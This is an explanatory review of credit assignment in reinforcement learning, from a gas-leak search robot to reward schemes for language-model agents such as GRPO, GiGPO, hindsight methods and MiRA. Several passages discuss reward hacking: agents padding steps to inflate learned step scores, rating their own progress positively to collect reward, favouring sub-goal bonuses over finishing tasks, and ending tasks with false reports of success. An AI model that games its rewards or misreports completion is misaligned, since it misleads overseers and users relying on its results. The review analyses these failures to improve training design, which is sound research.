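Some goals can't be shown in a photograph. In *Autonomous Goal Detection and Cessation in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Wen and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that searches a 30-by-30-metre area for the source of an invisible gas leak. It can measure the gas only at its own position, and the readings are noisy. The simulator provides no reward and no signal when the robot has found the source.

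The robot keeps a large set of guesses about the location, called particles, each with a weight $w_i$. After a measurement $o$, it multiplies each weight by the probability of getting that measurement if guess $\Theta_i$ were right, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,P(o\mid\Theta_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(o\mid\Theta_j)}.$$

For example, if two guesses start with equal weight and the measurement has a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. When a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, the robot draws a new set, mostly from those few.

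The success test uses only the standard deviation of the guesses. If this is below a threshold $\zeta$, the robot gives itself a positive reward and stops. Otherwise, it gets no reward and continues.

Shi and colleagues added this rule to three learning algorithms and tested them on 1,000 new leaks. With the best of the three, the reported success rate rose from 88.21 per cent with 100 particles to 95.27 per cent with 4,000. Infotaxis, an older method that chooses the move expected to reduce uncertainty most, reached 88.39 per cent with 4,000. In a separate comparison of thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the best algorithm reached 99.13 per cent at 0.9, the loosest.

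Shi and colleagues attribute the 99.13 per cent success rate to the robot gathering more confidence before it stops. But under their own rule, a higher threshold lets the robot stop with less confidence, while its guesses are still further apart. The searches also became shorter as the threshold rose, as one would expect if the robot was stopping when less certain. Shi and colleagues also warn that a very loose threshold can inflate the success rate by making the task easier. They say this effect starts at about 0.6, and the threshold that produced the 99.13 per cent is within that range.

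The percentages also may not measure accuracy. The method treats the source as found once the spread is below $\zeta$, and Shi and colleagues state no separate limit on how far the estimate may be from the true location. If they scored the tests by this rule, 99.13 per cent is the share of searches in which the robot became confident enough to stop. In one passage they instead connect success with the robot's distance from the true source, but they compare that distance with the same threshold. On either reading, raising $\zeta$ makes the test easier to pass.

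Suppose the robot's belief about the source's position is accurate and bell-shaped, with the same standard deviation in both directions. The source is within a metre of the best estimate 99.6 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres when the robot stops, but only 46 per cent of the time if it is 0.9 metres.

A narrow belief can also be wrong altogether, because the spread measures how well the guesses agree with each other and not how close they are to the truth. This can happen in at least two ways:

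- The robot may lose the right answer. A few misleading readings can give nearly all the weight to a cluster of wrong guesses, and the next set then consists mostly of near copies of them. The spread is small, but no guess near the true source is left to gain weight later. Shi and colleagues move the new guesses around slightly to reduce this risk, and using more particles helps too.
- The robot's model of the gas may be wrong. Shi and colleagues assume that it can measure everything except the source's location directly, including the wind. If its wind direction is off by 10 degrees, an estimate of a source 20 metres upwind could be off by about 3.5 metres. All the guesses would shift together, so the spread would give no warning.

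Training could make such errors more common, because the robot is rewarded for narrowing its belief whether or not the belief is right. Its calculations are approximate, so a route that tends to make the guesses converge too early can earn as much reward as one that finds the leak. The robot could therefore learn to choose routes that leave it confident in a wrong answer, without anything like a delusion box. With an exact model and exact calculations, its choice of where to measure couldn't systematically mislead it. Over many leaks, areas given a probability of 95 per cent would contain the leak 95 per cent of the time.

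In a further experiment with 100 searches, the estimates tended to move closer to the true source, which suggests that the method often works. But that experiment used a smaller area and always placed the source in the same corner. A stricter test would be easy to run in simulation, where the true location is known. Researchers could let the robot use its own threshold to decide when to stop, then count the search as a success only if its estimate is within a fixed distance of the leak.

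## Crediting the steps of language models, 2021 to 2026

Even with a perfect test of success, credit assignment is a severe problem for language models. They write text by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In maths training, a program typically compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model gets no other feedback on a solution that may be thousands of tokens long.

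### One verdict on a long answer

An *outcome reward* is given for the final result alone, while a *process reward* is given for individual steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains the difference in terms of what the learner can observe. With an outcome reward, the learner observes what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct, so it can judge a step only by whether attempts that contain it tend to end better.

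Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. About 36 per cent of solutions succeed. After a failure, the chance that a particular step was wrong is 7.8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before the result was known. With 100 steps, the chance rises only to 5.03 per cent. A success is more informative in this example, because it shows that every step was right. But real solutions can contain mistakes that are harmless or cancel out, and a correct answer then leads to credit for the wrong steps too.

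The problem is worse for *agents*, language models that work over many turns, calling a tool such as a search engine in each turn and reading the result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
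| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |

If an agent makes a bad tool call in turn 3, then takes forty sensible steps and still fails, a penalty based only on the final result falls equally on every step. Tools add another difficulty because they can return different results each time, so researchers often can't go back to turn 3 and try something else. A search query is also harder to judge than a line of algebra, because whether it was a good one may depend on what it finds. A query that finds nothing may still have been a sensible choice, given what the agent knew.

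It is hard to say how much worse this makes learning. Zhang estimates that over 100 turns, the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise, but later says that no such multiplier holds in general.

### Comparing attempts in a group

One way to give each token its own credit is to train a second network to estimate values, usually by temporal-difference learning. For a language model, this network can be as large as the policy itself, and its estimates may be poor when rewards are rare. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

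$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

The advantage replaces the reward in the basic training rule for policies, and every token in the attempt gets the same one.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of a successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each token of a failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. (The sample standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Training pushes the model towards everything in the two successes, including harmless mistakes, and away from everything in the six failures, including correct steps. Over many groups, good steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, so they gain on balance, but this can take very many attempts.

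If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt was one step from success. All eight fail in about 10 per cent of groups if the model succeeds one time in four, but in 92 per cent if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Success, without dividing | Failure, without dividing |
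|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The only success in a group is reinforced most strongly, even if it is a false positive. Dividing by the standard deviation increases this effect. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn that this division can give very easy and very hard tasks too much influence, and they also tested a version without it.

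### Three ways to score a step

The most direct way to get process rewards is to have people read solutions and mark each step as right or wrong. This is expensive, especially for advanced maths.

Math-Shepherd (2024) estimates the step labels automatically. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if enough of the completions reach the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed from step 3 but only one of eight from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. At eight completions per step, testing a 20-step solution takes 160 completions. OmegaPRM (2024) uses a divide-and-conquer search instead. If the same solution has one fatal mistake, OmegaPRM can test the middle step first and then search the half that contains the mistake. This takes about five tests, or 40 completions.

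These labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. If the model usually corrects its own mistakes, a wrong step will get a good label. A correct step will get a bad label when the model is too weak to finish the problem.

The third approach credits each step with the change in the chance of success. In this example, a model solves a problem in five steps, starting with a 50 per cent chance:

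| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| Continues with the wrong figure | 0.20 | 0 |
| Notices the slip and corrects it | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Gives the right answer | 1.00 | +0.30 |

GRPO would give all five steps the same positive advantage. Here, the slip loses credit and the correction gets the most. The credits add up to 0.50, the final result minus the starting chance of success. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the chance of success as the potential, so the model can't raise its total by adding pointless steps. Zhang describes SPA-RL, a 2025 method for agents. It trains a small network to estimate progress and rewards each step by the increase in that estimate.

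This works only if the estimates are fairly precise. With eight completions, an estimate near 50 per cent is typically off by about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates by about 25. Eight completions would therefore usually reveal the slip in the table but not the 5-point gain from setting up the equation.

### Whether process reward is better

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct, using only the final answers as labels. They then used its scores to choose among many solutions to each problem. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process feedback on the same kind of problem. Both produced about equally accurate final answers, but correct reasoning required process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. Their best system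 had faulty reasoning in 3.4 per cent of the solutions with correct answers, compared with 14.0 per cent for the best earlier result.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, found a clearer advantage for process feedback on harder problems. To compare process and outcome feedback fairly, they replaced human labellers with a large reward model trained on human step labels. They then trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using one of three kinds of label: the large model's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Each smaller model picked the solution it rated best out of 500. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and checking the final answer gave the worst.

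A final-answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* cautions that its maths problems probably exaggerate this weakness, and treats the large model's labels for whole solutions as the more relevant baseline. Step labels beat that baseline too. But the experiment tested only how well reward models choose among finished solutions. It did not test how well they train the model that writes them. In 2025, DeepSeek showed with R1 that training on outcome reward could produce strong reasoning without step labels.

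Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome reward is in principle no harder to learn from than process reward, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Their proof assumes that the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. They suggest that any gap in practice is likely to come from the algorithms. They also prove that any policy's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice, can serve as an optimal process reward when the learner has a verifier or can complete attempts from intermediate points. The credits in the five-step example are advantages of this kind, so a learner can produce good step scores from outcome reward if it has enough compute to run the completions.

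A polynomial factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for a solution of $n$ steps, outcome supervision needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as process supervision. That ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The proof uses $n$ hypothetical solvers that are each unusually error-prone at a different step but succeed equally often overall, so their final answers don't reveal which step is weak. The theorem establishes only how the ratio grows with $n$, but the paper also reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20-step solutions.

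The two results are compatible, because $n/\ln n$ is less than $n$. They differ mainly in whether a factor of 7 or 20 matters, and it usually does to someone paying for training. But if process supervision needs 6.7 times fewer solutions and 20 labels for each one, it needs about three times as many labels in total as outcome supervision. It then saves money only if a step label costs less than about a third as much as a check of the final answer.

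### Step scores as a target

A model can exploit learned step scores much as a robot can exploit an image classifier. The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives this risk as one reason for not using a learned process reward in large-scale training.

The way a system combines its step scores can make them easier to exploit. Zhang summarises the argument behind PURE, a 2025 method, which is that adding up the scores encourages a model to write many safe-looking steps. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 3.6. A wrong solution with one bad step at 0.1 and ten padding steps at 0.9 totals 9.1. PURE instead values each point in a solution by the lowest score among the remaining steps, so at the start the correct solution is worth 0.9 and the padded one 0.1. This removes the incentive to pad, but the scorer must still give the bad step a low score.

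The risk is greater when the agent scores itself. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment earns 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. Over 50 steps, an agent that always assessed its progress as positive could collect 5, while completing the task earns only 1. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore these rewards for the first 40 training updates, then phase them in, and phase them out before training ends.

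Their experiments separate the effect of writing the assessments from the effect of rewarding them. The table shows success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| Agent also writes assessments | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| Assessments also earn reward | 96.9% | 78.1% |

Having the agent assess its progress before acting accounted for about half the gain on ALFWorld and most of the 6-point gain on WebShop. Rewarding those assessments accounted for the rest, which was less than 1 point on WebShop.

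### Comparing actions from the same state

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as heating some food and putting it away. WebShop is a simulated online shop with over 1.1 million products. In both, several attempts at one task often pass through the same room or page, and Feng and colleagues use these repeats to compare actions. Their method, GiGPO, works like this:

1. Run eight attempts at a task from the same starting state, and calculate each attempt's advantage as in GRPO.
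2. Find every state that occurs more than once, within or across attempts.
3. Give each action taken from that state a score equal to the discounted reward that followed.
4. Compare the score with the average for that state, and add the result to the attempt's advantage.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts that reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent opens the second item, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the other, the agent moves to the next page and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no division by the standard deviation, the scores are:

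| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open the second item | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The order is right, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent later recovered. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because when the agent opened the first item, it already had information that the second was wrong, which it lacked on its earlier visit to the same page.

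In ALFWorld, the method's extra calculations added only about half a second to a training round of about six minutes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 77.6 per cent with GRPO to about 90 per cent with this method on ALFWorld, and from 66.1 to as much as 75.2 per cent on WebShop. More than 65 per cent of states in ALFWorld occurred more than once, but if no state recurs, the method gives the same credit as GRPO. This could easily happen on real websites, where two visits to a page may differ in small ways.

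### Judging a step in hindsight

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses the action's own probability. As *GraphHCA* (2026) explains, same-state comparison looks only at what followed each action in the sampled attempts. Hindsight methods ask how much more likely the action looks once the outcome is known. By Bayes' rule, this shows how much the action helped:

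$$\frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state, success})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{state, action})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{state})}.$$

Suppose an agent on the results page opens the first item in 20 per cent of attempts, and 25 per cent of all attempts from that page succeed. If the agent opened the first item in 60 per cent of the successful attempts, the ratio is 60/20, or 3. Opening that item therefore triples the chance of success, from 25 to 75 per cent.

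The original method had to train a separate model to estimate the probability of an action given the outcome. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the agent's own language model instead. They add the successful outcome to its prompt and measure the probability that the model then assigns to the action it took. The model doesn't have to generate any new text, and this step takes about 8 per cent of the training time. In WebShop, their agents finished in about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 for agents trained with GRPO.

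Their method, HCAPO, doesn't calculate the ratio in the formula, however. It divides the hindsight probability of each action by the average for the attempt, which favours actions that were likely anyway. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, instead measure the probability of each action both with and without the outcome in the prompt. The difference shows in an attempt with two actions:

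| Action | Probability before | Probability given the outcome | Weight in HCAPO | Weight in RELACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the results page | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Open the right item | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

HCAPO gives the routine first action more weight, even though knowing the outcome made no difference to that action. RELACE combines hindsight with GiGPO's comparison by multiplying the discounted reward by its weight and then comparing the results among actions from the same state.

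In both methods, the probabilities come from a model's guess about which actions fit the outcome. Zhang points out that this guess may not separate luck from real contribution, and proves that records of past attempts sometimes don't contain enough information to do so either. Suppose an agent uses server A half the time and server B the other half, following a hidden signal that the records leave out, and always succeeds. A may always work while B works only when the signal selects it, or the reverse may be true. Choosing A over B raises the average chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second, but the records are identical. Researchers could find out which case is true by restoring the same state and trying both servers, but this is often slow or impossible with real tools.

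### Mixing credit for the attempt and the step

Credit for the whole attempt reflects the result that matters but treats every step alike. Credit for the step is more specific, but it often rests on a handful of comparisons. GiGPO and HCAPO add the two in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the proportions from step to step, in a method called GACA:

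$$A = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{attempt}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda = \min(0.5 + 0.25c,\; 1).$$

Here $c$ measures how improbable the response was under the model's own probabilities, relative to the average for the attempt. The idea is that an unusual response is more likely to occur where the choice of action matters.

Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73, but one of its steps compares badly with others from the same state and gets −0.5. If the response was routine, with $c$ = 0.4, then $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the combined credit is +0.39. If the response was twice as surprising as average, $\lambda$ is 1 and the credit is −0.5, so training discourages the step even though the attempt succeeded.

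The paper tested each part of the method on ALFWorld, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same training procedure throughout:

| Credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Attempt only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.05% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.54% |
| GACA | 96.88% |

This is fairly good evidence that attempt and step credit work better together. The evidence for varying the mixture is weaker, because the gain over the best fixed mixture was under 4 points. GACA's figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, with checkpoints tested every five updates.

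### The same small tasks

The 2026 papers report high success rates. These are for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Method | Kind of credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as Feng and colleagues report it | Attempt | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO, better of two versions | Attempt and same state | 86.7% | 67.4% |
| HCAPO | Attempt and hindsight | 87.0% | 68.5% |
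| RELACE | Attempt, hindsight and same state | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| GACA | Attempt and same state, in varying proportions | 96.9% | 81.0% |

These results are not a reliable ranking, because the papers took most of their baselines from earlier work that used different software and training lengths. GACA's reported lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is 24 points, but about 13 of those points probably come from other differences in training and evaluation, since GACA's own attempt-only version reached 85.94 per cent. GiGPO's success rate on the same task is 86.7 per cent in its original paper, about 90.9 in the comparison by Chakrabarti and Indurthi, and 93.3 in a later rerun that let the agent see more of the history. On WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues report 73.8 per cent for HCAPO and 72.8 for GiGPO, but they leave out the other version of GiGPO, which reached 75.2.

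All five papers that trained agents on ALFWorld and WebShop used Qwen models with at most 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld allows up to 50 steps and WebShop usually 15, far fewer than many software tasks need. ALFWorld also leaves little room for improvement. Chakrabarti and Indurthi report that OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, with no special training, completed 86 per cent of ALFWorld tasks but only about 25 per cent of WebShop tasks.

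Zhang finds that few agent papers share a benchmark. In the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, 9 of the 27 on agents or groups of agents reported repeated training runs, as did 1 of the 15 on reasoning. Zhang therefore declines to rank the methods, and notes that nobody has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of computing is better used to assign credit more finely or to make more attempts.

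In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on the harder task of answering questions that take many searches. Their agent periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that provided important evidence. Since an agent could cite every turn, the method compares citations across the group of attempts. A turn gets extra credit if several successful attempts and no failed ones cite it, but none if both kinds do. The method beat the best alternative by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions. Another language model judged the answers.

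None of these agent methods works when every attempt in a group fails. GiGPO compares rewards that are all 0, HCAPO and RELACE multiply a reward of 0 by their weights, and Self-Credit rescales an advantage of 0. An agent that has never completed a task needs another source of feedback, such as credit for reaching sub-goals.

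## Sub-goals in language-model agents, 2022 to 2026

Language models offer two new sources of sub-goals. A model can state them in words, or researchers can look for them in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it works. Written sub-goals came first. In 2022, Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google had a language model suggest the next step for a household robot, and weighted each suggestion by a separate estimate of how likely the robot was to carry it out successfully. The same year, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which has a model write a line of reasoning before each action. Neither method used reward to teach the language model which sub-goals to choose.

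### A checklist for a web agent

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses written sub-goals for both planning and training. The team tested its agents on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a map and the programming site GitLab. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in 48 per cent of its attempts, typically by repeating the same few actions.

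The same model writes the sub-goals. It receives the task, the current page and a few worked examples from each kind of site. For the task of checking a to-do list on GitLab and opening the first item, the checklist is:

1. Open GitLab and log in to the right account.
2. Go to the to-do page.
3. Review the list of active items.
4. Open the first item.

In the planning version, which involves no training, Gemini reviews its past actions at every step, checks off the sub-goals it has achieved and plans towards the next one. This raised its success rate from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent, or about 15 more tasks. Gemini got stuck less often, in 40 per cent of attempts, but the share of attempts it ended wrongly rose from 9.5 to 12 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the extra thinking that the checklist prompts, regardless of the quality of the sub-goals.

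### Turning the checklist into reward

The training method, MiRA, applies the same idea to Gemma3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters:

1. The agent attempts a task, and a judge model from an earlier system, WebRL, passes or fails the whole attempt.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro works out when the agent completed each sub-goal.
3. Each step of a successful attempt gets a progress label between 0 and 1, which rises in a straight line from one sub-goal to the next.
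4. A separate network learns to predict these labels from the task, the current page and the actions so far.
5. During training, each action earns a bonus proportional to the rise in predicted progress, in addition to the final reward.

Suppose an agent completes three sub-goals at steps 2, 4 and 6, and the attempt ends at step 9. The labels are 0.33 at step 2 and 0.67 at step 4. The last third is spread over the steps from 4 to 9, so step 7 gets 0.87 and only step 9 gets 1. This gives the agent an incentive to finish the task after completing the last sub-goal.

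The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, except that the agent keeps whatever potential it has at the end. Wang and colleagues accept that practical shaping of this kind gives up the formal guarantee. The bonus could bias the agent away from completing the task, although they later write that it doesn't. Suppose the bonus is half the predicted progress. One route always completes three of the four sub-goals and then hits a dead end, for a reward of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Another skips the sub-goals, gets no progress bonus and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.30. Training would favour the first route, even though it never completes the task.

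### How much the sub-goals added

Gemma3-12B went from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent on WebArena-Lite, but most of that rise came before MiRA's reinforcement learning began:

| Training of Gemma3-12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then WebRL (no sub-goals) | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the progress network | about 35% |
| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

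Imitation accounts for two-thirds of the increase. The sub-goal bonus accounts for about 8 points, or 13 tasks, which is more than the other reinforcement learning methods gained over imitation.

Other parts of MiRA mattered about as much. Its update rule can make good recorded actions more likely and bad ones less likely. When the researchers substituted a rule that can only make good actions more likely, success reached 33 per cent. MiRA also estimates advantages by combining the total reward that followed an action with a one-step temporal-difference error. With the one-step error alone, success fell to about 25 per cent early in training, because the value network was still inaccurate, and then recovered to about 37 per cent.

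### Whether the milestones are hard objectives

Wang and colleagues consider learned process rewards noisy and easy to over-optimise, and describe their own milestone-based approach as "replacing soft rewards with hard objectives" that can be verified. Each milestone is worded explicitly, but errors can still come from the language model that checks whether the agent has reached it, the second model that checks whether the whole attempt succeeded, and the third network that turns the milestones into a bonus.

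The paper's own validation supports a weaker claim, that the share of sub-goals completed is a useful measure of progress. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had the higher share about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. But only 79 per cent of attempts succeeded at the task when the checker marked every sub-goal complete. Of the successful attempts, 60 per cent had every sub-goal marked complete, partly because agents sometimes found another route. These figures test the checklist and the checker together, so they don't show how often the checker was right about a single sub-goal.

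Some of the sub-goals could be hard objectives that a program can check. For example, a program can confirm that the agent is on GitLab's to-do page by looking at the address. But "review the list of active items" leaves no trace on the website. In the paper's example, the agent marks this sub-goal complete because it had already listed the items in its own reasoning.

The final judge is a bigger weakness, because its verdict supplies the main reward. According to Wang and colleagues, it often passes an attempt for reaching the right page without checking the details of the answer. After training, the agent got stuck in about 21 per cent of attempts, down from 33 per cent after imitation, but wrong endings rose to about 31 per cent. If that is a share of all attempts, roughly four in ten of the attempts the agent presented as finished were wrong. The benchmark could detect these errors because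 its rules are separate from the training judge. In MiRA, a false pass distorts training in two ways, because the attempt earns the final reward and its steps enter the progress network's training data with labels that rise to 1.

Wang and colleagues consider it better for an agent to end a task wrongly than to get stuck, because it has at least learned to navigate. That makes sense for research, but for someone relying on the agent, a false report of success can be worse than an obvious failure.

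### Ten checks in a row

Even a good checker makes a long checklist unreliable. Suppose a task has ten sub-goals, and each check is right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten checks are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If the checks were independent, each would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time for the whole list to be right 95 per cent of the time. Checks by the same model are probably not independent. At the same accuracy per check, shared blind spots would make entirely correct lists more common, but each wrong list would contain more errors.

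How much an error matters depends on how the system uses the check. In training, random errors partly average out over many attempts, but consistent ones don't. In planning, one wrong tick can misdirect the rest of the attempt, but the planning version of MiRA reviews the checklist at every step, so it may notice an earlier mistake.

Using fewer sub-goals reduces the number of times a system must check whether it has reached one. In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) had a language model divide a small grid-world task into sub-goals for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Three sub-goals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked better than five, which added separate steps for walking to the key and to the door.

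### Separate credit for the sub-goal and the action

Unlike MiRA, which rewards progress through a checklist, *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bad sub-goal from a good one carried out badly. At each turn, the agent writes whether to keep or switch its sub-goal, then the sub-goal itself, then an action. One language model writes all three, but each gets its own advantage. A sub-goal's credit depends on the rewards received while it was active and the value of the state where it ended. An action's credit depends on whether it improved the agent's prospects under that sub-goal.

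The credit for the decision to keep or switch is

$$A = (y-\beta)\,(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a switch and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the probability of switching, and the two values are the expected rewards with a new sub-goal and with the old one. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, and the agent switches 40 per cent of the time, a switch gets 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.12 and keeping the sub-goal gets −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08.

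As in option-critic, nothing in this formula rewards the agent for sticking with a sub-goal. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that HiPER agents ended training by replacing a sub-goal after only one turn on more than half of all turns. A sub-goal that lasts one turn is little more than a comment on the next action. Their remedy, STAC, subtracts a small cost from the switching credit when the agent drops a sub-goal too soon or keeps it too long. On ALFWorld, early replacements fell from 55 to 7 per cent of turns, and success rose on both benchmarks:

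| Model | Benchmark | HiPER | HiPER with STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

Each figure is the average of only three runs, each measured at its best checkpoint. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first gain is 0.2 to 16 points.

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent judge when a sub-goal is complete. The system then replaces the detailed history of that sub-goal with a short record, which keeps the prompt from growing. A program also penalizes clear errors, such as naming an object that isn't there or repeating an action that changes nothing. These rules are closer to hard objectives than MiRA's milestones are, but they catch only some failures and can't confirm that a sub-goal has been achieved.

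With a 3-billion-parameter model, HIPIF succeeded in 96.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.3 without the penalties and 73.9 without sub-goals or shortened histories. The category scores for the 73.9 result are identical to those listed for two other methods, which suggests a copying error. Plain GRPO scored a similar 73.4. The experiment removed both the sub-goals and the shortened histories at once, so it can't show which helped more.

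An agent can fail a task by marking a sub-goal complete too early. In one example, the task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. Without the step in which it reflects on whether a sub-goal is complete, the agent placed the first roll, then moved on to placing the second before it had found one, and the attempt failed. In HIPIF, wrongly marking a sub-goal complete also discards most of the history that might have revealed the mistake.

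Peng and colleagues reported that HiPER, which uses explicit sub-goals, achieved a 97.4 per cent success rate on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, ahead of GiGPO, which has no explicit sub-goals. Diao and colleagues compared the two methods on a smaller model and found GiGPO ahead, at 93.8 per cent to HiPER's 88.3. With a smaller model still, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues found HiPER 24 points ahead. It isn't yet clear when explicit sub-goals work better than carefully assigning credit to individual steps.

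### Finding sub-goals inside a model

All these methods need the agent to put its sub-goals into words. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for sub-goals that a network had learned without anyone stating them. They used two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid must step on coloured squares in a set order, and one wrong colour ends the attempt. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and visiting a pair in order counts as one sub-goal. In the second, a four-legged robot, the "ant", must follow a similar course by controlling its eight joints.

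The method has four stages:

1. A sequence model learns to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings include no rewards, task descriptions or sub-goals.
2. The researchers freeze this model and add a controller, which changes the model's activations about halfway through the network. The controller learns to improve the predictions, and at this stage it can see the whole recording, including what happens later.
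3. As part of the same training, a switching unit learns when the controller should change what it is doing.
4. A new policy, which sees only the past, takes over the choice of what the controller does. It learns from a reward of 1 for completing the whole course.

The controller's current instruction is a short list of numbers, the code $z_t$. The switching unit mixes the previous code with a newly proposed one, $\tilde z_t$:

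$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

A $\beta_t$ near 0 keeps the old code, and a $\beta_t$ near 1 replaces it with the new one. After training, $\beta_t$ was almost always close to 0 or 1, and the switches matched the real changes of sub-goal almost perfectly, although the system was trained without sub-goal labels.

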